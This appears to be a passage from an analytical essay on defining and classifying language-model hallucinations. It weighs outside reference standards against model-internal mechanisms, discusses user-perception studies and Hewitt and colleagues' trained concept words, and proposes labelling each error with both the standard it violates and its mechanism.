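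An answer's inconsistency with the training data can have several causes. The fact may have been missing from the data, or the model may have failed to learn it, or learned it but failed to recall it. Bang and colleagues therefore list the possible sources of hallucination separately from the types.

### An answer that becomes wrong overnight

The strongest argument for human standards is that the same computation can produce a correct answer one day and an error the next. Suppose Anna Reed is the mayor of a small town when a model's training ends. On 30 April, a user asks who the mayor is, and the model answers "Anna Reed" under greedy decoding. On 1 May, Tom Hale takes office. Another user sends exactly the same prompt, which contains no date, and the model again answers "Anna Reed". (The town and both mayors are invented.)

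The weights and the prompt haven't changed, so the hidden states are the same, apart from numerical noise. A probe would receive the same numbers both times, so it couldn't mark the first answer as right and the second as wrong. Sparse autoencoders, attention knockout and repeated sampling would fail for the same reason. Only a source outside the model, such as the town council's website, can show that the second answer is an error.

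*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) includes the outside standard in its formal definition of hallucination. A function *f* gives the only correct output, *f*(*s*), for every input *s*, and a model hallucinates when it fails to reproduce *f*. For the question about the mayor, *f*(*s*) changes from "Anna Reed" on 30 April to "Tom Hale" on 1 May, while the model stays the same.

Adding the date to the prompt would change the hidden states. If the model had learned that this town elects its mayors in late April, a probe might then detect a higher risk that the answer was out of date. But it would detect the same risk if Reed had won another term. A search tool could give the model Hale's name, but then the hidden states would reflect the change of mayor only because an outside source had supplied that information.

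One could also argue that the second answer is not the model's error. The answer matches the training data on both days, so Bang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination on either. That seems fair when judging how well the model learned, but the second user still received the wrong name. Xu and colleagues' scheme would probably label the answer a factual recall error, even though the model recalled exactly what it had learned.

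Facts about the world are only one possible standard. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that every definition of the term assumes three things:

- a reference world model, which sets out what is true;
- a view function, which specifies what information the model can observe;
- a conflict policy, which decides what happens when sources disagree.

Whether an answer about the mayor is an error depends on the date, so the reference world model has to include one. In the earlier example of the document that misdated Google's founding to 2001, whether "1998" is an error depends on the conflict policy.

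Sometimes the standard that makes an answer wrong is not written down anywhere. Kalai and colleagues imagine a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and receives an answer about mobile phones. Nobody could identify the error from the prompt and response alone, or from the model's hidden states, because the user never said which kind of phone they meant.

This is consistent with Orgad and colleagues' experiments, which used reference answers to label outputs right or wrong. But it limits what a model-centred taxonomy can replace, because such a taxonomy can describe how the model produced "Anna Reed" but can't determine by itself whether the name is wrong.

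### What readers notice

An error also has different consequences depending on whether the reader catches it. This is the argument for *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, which asks users to rate ten statements about a model's output from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The statements form five pairs, each with one favourable and one unfavourable statement. The score for a pair is

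(rating of the favourable statement − rating of the unfavourable statement) / 4,

and the overall score is the average of the five. It runs from −1 to +1, with higher scores for output that seems more reliable.

The validation study had 193 participants, each of whom tested two of five chatbots. They asked questions whose answers they could check, as well as trick questions about things such as non-existent people. The average score was 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for sources and 0.09 for non-deceptive presentation. Participants were less satisfied with how the chatbots presented and supported their claims than with their accuracy. The trick questions were meant to provoke errors, so these scores don't describe ordinary use.

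The scale needs neither reference answers nor access to the model, but it can't record an error that the user misses. Someone who trusted the answer "Anna Reed" might give it the top score for accuracy. The paper presents the scale as a measure of perceived reliability and states that nobody has yet compared its scores with an objective measure of hallucination.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, examined how people come to miss errors. The participants were six researchers from their own team. Two analysts wrote the questions, a manager put them to four chatbots and concealed which chatbot had given each answer, and three evaluators judged the answers. (The text names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat, but a summary table lists Claude and Copilot instead of the last two.)

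The study had three rounds:

1. Ten questions about real events, which evaluators scored on five-point scales for qualities such as correctness and relevance.
2. Seven questions about everyday problems, with simpler forms that also asked about clarity and satisfaction.
3. Six questions designed to mislead, many about things that don't exist, for which evaluators reported whether they saw errors.

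The analysts judged the answers themselves before reading the evaluators' comments, to avoid hindsight bias. They found that evaluators tended to reward long answers and large numbers of references, even when the references were poor. Evaluators also confused the criteria, for example by treating a lack of depth as a lack of correctness. One question was about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly stated that the charter didn't exist, but then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field. The analysts considered this list speculative and misleading, but none of the three evaluators reported a problem.

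Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the model and the reader create an error together. Their evidence better supports a narrower claim, that readers affect whether anyone notices an error. To say that the evaluators had overlooked a mistake, the analysts needed a standard that didn't depend on the evaluators' reactions. Without a charter, the analysts had no changes to list, whether or not anyone objected.

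The study was also too small to show how common such oversights are, and it did not vary length or references while keeping the content constant. But the observed preference for longer answers agrees with a 2025 study the paper cites, by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer answers increased users' trust even when they were less accurate.

### Identifying errors and sorting them

A defender of model-centred taxonomies can accept all this and reply that an outside standard identifies the errors while internal states sort them by cause. Consider three wrong answers to questions about mayors:

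- The model names Anna Reed, who has left office.
- The model has stored the right mayor of another town, but gives the name of a better-known mayor from a neighbouring one.
- The model has no information about a third town and produces a plausible name.

Checking a council website reveals only that each name is wrong. Evidence from inside the model might distinguish the failed recall in the second case from the guess in the third, and so suggest a different remedy for each.

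This division of labour is reasonable, but some causes lie outside the model, so sorting errors by cause also requires some outside information. Inside the model, the outdated answer would look like a correct one, because it was correct until Reed left office. To explain the error, someone needs to know when the training data ended and when the mayor changed.

### Names for the model's own categories

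If researchers find internal categories, they will have to name them, and Hewitt and colleagues warn that familiar names encourage confirmation bias. Their example is a neural network unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which its discoverers called a "sentiment neuron". Calling the concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't found. A label such as "failed recall" carries the same risk because it brings in assumptions about human memory.

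A new word can also have a practical use. Hewitt and colleagues added one to the vocabulary of the open model Gemma to stand for the model's own notion of a good response. They had Gemma write several responses to each instruction and score them, then trained the new word's embedding to favour the highest-scoring response over the lowest. They kept all other weights fixed, so the model behaved exactly as before when a prompt didn't contain the word.

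When Gemma was asked for responses that were "extremely" good in the new sense, it scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average. Responses meant to be "extremely not" good in that sense averaged 3.2, although the training had never included the negated phrase. The difference suggests that the new word can combine with ordinary language. But Gemma scored its own responses, and the comparison didn't include the ordinary word "good", so it is unclear how much the new word added.

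Researchers could try the same method on errors by training a word on pairs of responses, one that belongs to an internal group and one that doesn't. Prompts containing the word might then show what the responses in the group have in common. This would not establish that the group is a sound category, since a word could also be trained on an arbitrary group. The embedding would work only with the model it was trained for, so researchers would have to train a new one for each model.

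Hewitt and colleagues argue that new concepts call for new words, even though people can always describe them at length using existing ones. They say long descriptions are awkward to use and hard to combine, just as it would be hard to talk about houses without the word "house". For errors, a reasonable compromise would be to give each category a neutral label and a plain description, so that researchers could revise the description without renaming the category.

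### A record with two labels

Anyone who collects errors could give each one two labels, one for the standard it violates and one for the mechanism that produced it. The first label should come with the reference the answer was compared with and the date of the comparison, and the second with the method used to assign it. "Unknown" should be an acceptable label for the mechanism. The table shows both labels for some of the earlier examples.

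| Answer | Standard violated | Mechanism | Evidence that would support the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna Reed", on 1 May | Must name the mayor on the day of the question | Normal recall of an outdated fact | The answer was right until 30 April, and the training data ended earlier |
| "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace | Must match his biography | Strong association with the subject | Blocking attention to his name greatly changes the output |
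| "Portland" as Brenda Johnston's birthplace | Must have some support | Guess of the right type | Blocking attention to her name changes the output very little |
| "1998", when the document gives 2001 | Must follow the document | Unknown | None yet |

When the labels are separate, either one can change without the other. If researchers later found that the model had ignored the document in the Google example, they could fill in the mechanism and leave the violated standard as it was. If the user had wanted the true year instead of the document's, the standard would change and "1998" would no longer be an error, but any finding about how the model produced it would still hold. The record could also note whether the reader noticed the error, but that is a consequence and shouldn't be part of either label.

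Labelling each error with both a standard and a mechanism has drawbacks. Eleven standards, as in Xu and colleagues' annotation scheme, and five mechanisms would give 55 combinations. A collection of 1,000 errors would average only about 18 per combination, and many combinations would probably be empty. Some errors will have several mechanisms, and different methods may assign different mechanisms to the same error, much as Ruscio and Thompson's three ways of reading a model's middle layers often disagreed. A mechanism label also applies to only one version of a model and may not hold after an update.

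Researchers could reduce the work by assigning the first label to every error and the second to a random sample. If 30% of a sample of 300 errors had a particular mechanism, the estimate for the whole collection would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, assuming the labels were accurate.

Lack of access is a harder problem, because assigning most mechanism labels requires the model's weights. Outsiders without the weights could enter a behavioural label instead, such as "same wrong answer in 29 of 30 samples", as long as they marked it as behavioural. The model's developers could add the missing mechanism labels, but outsiders couldn't check them without the weights.
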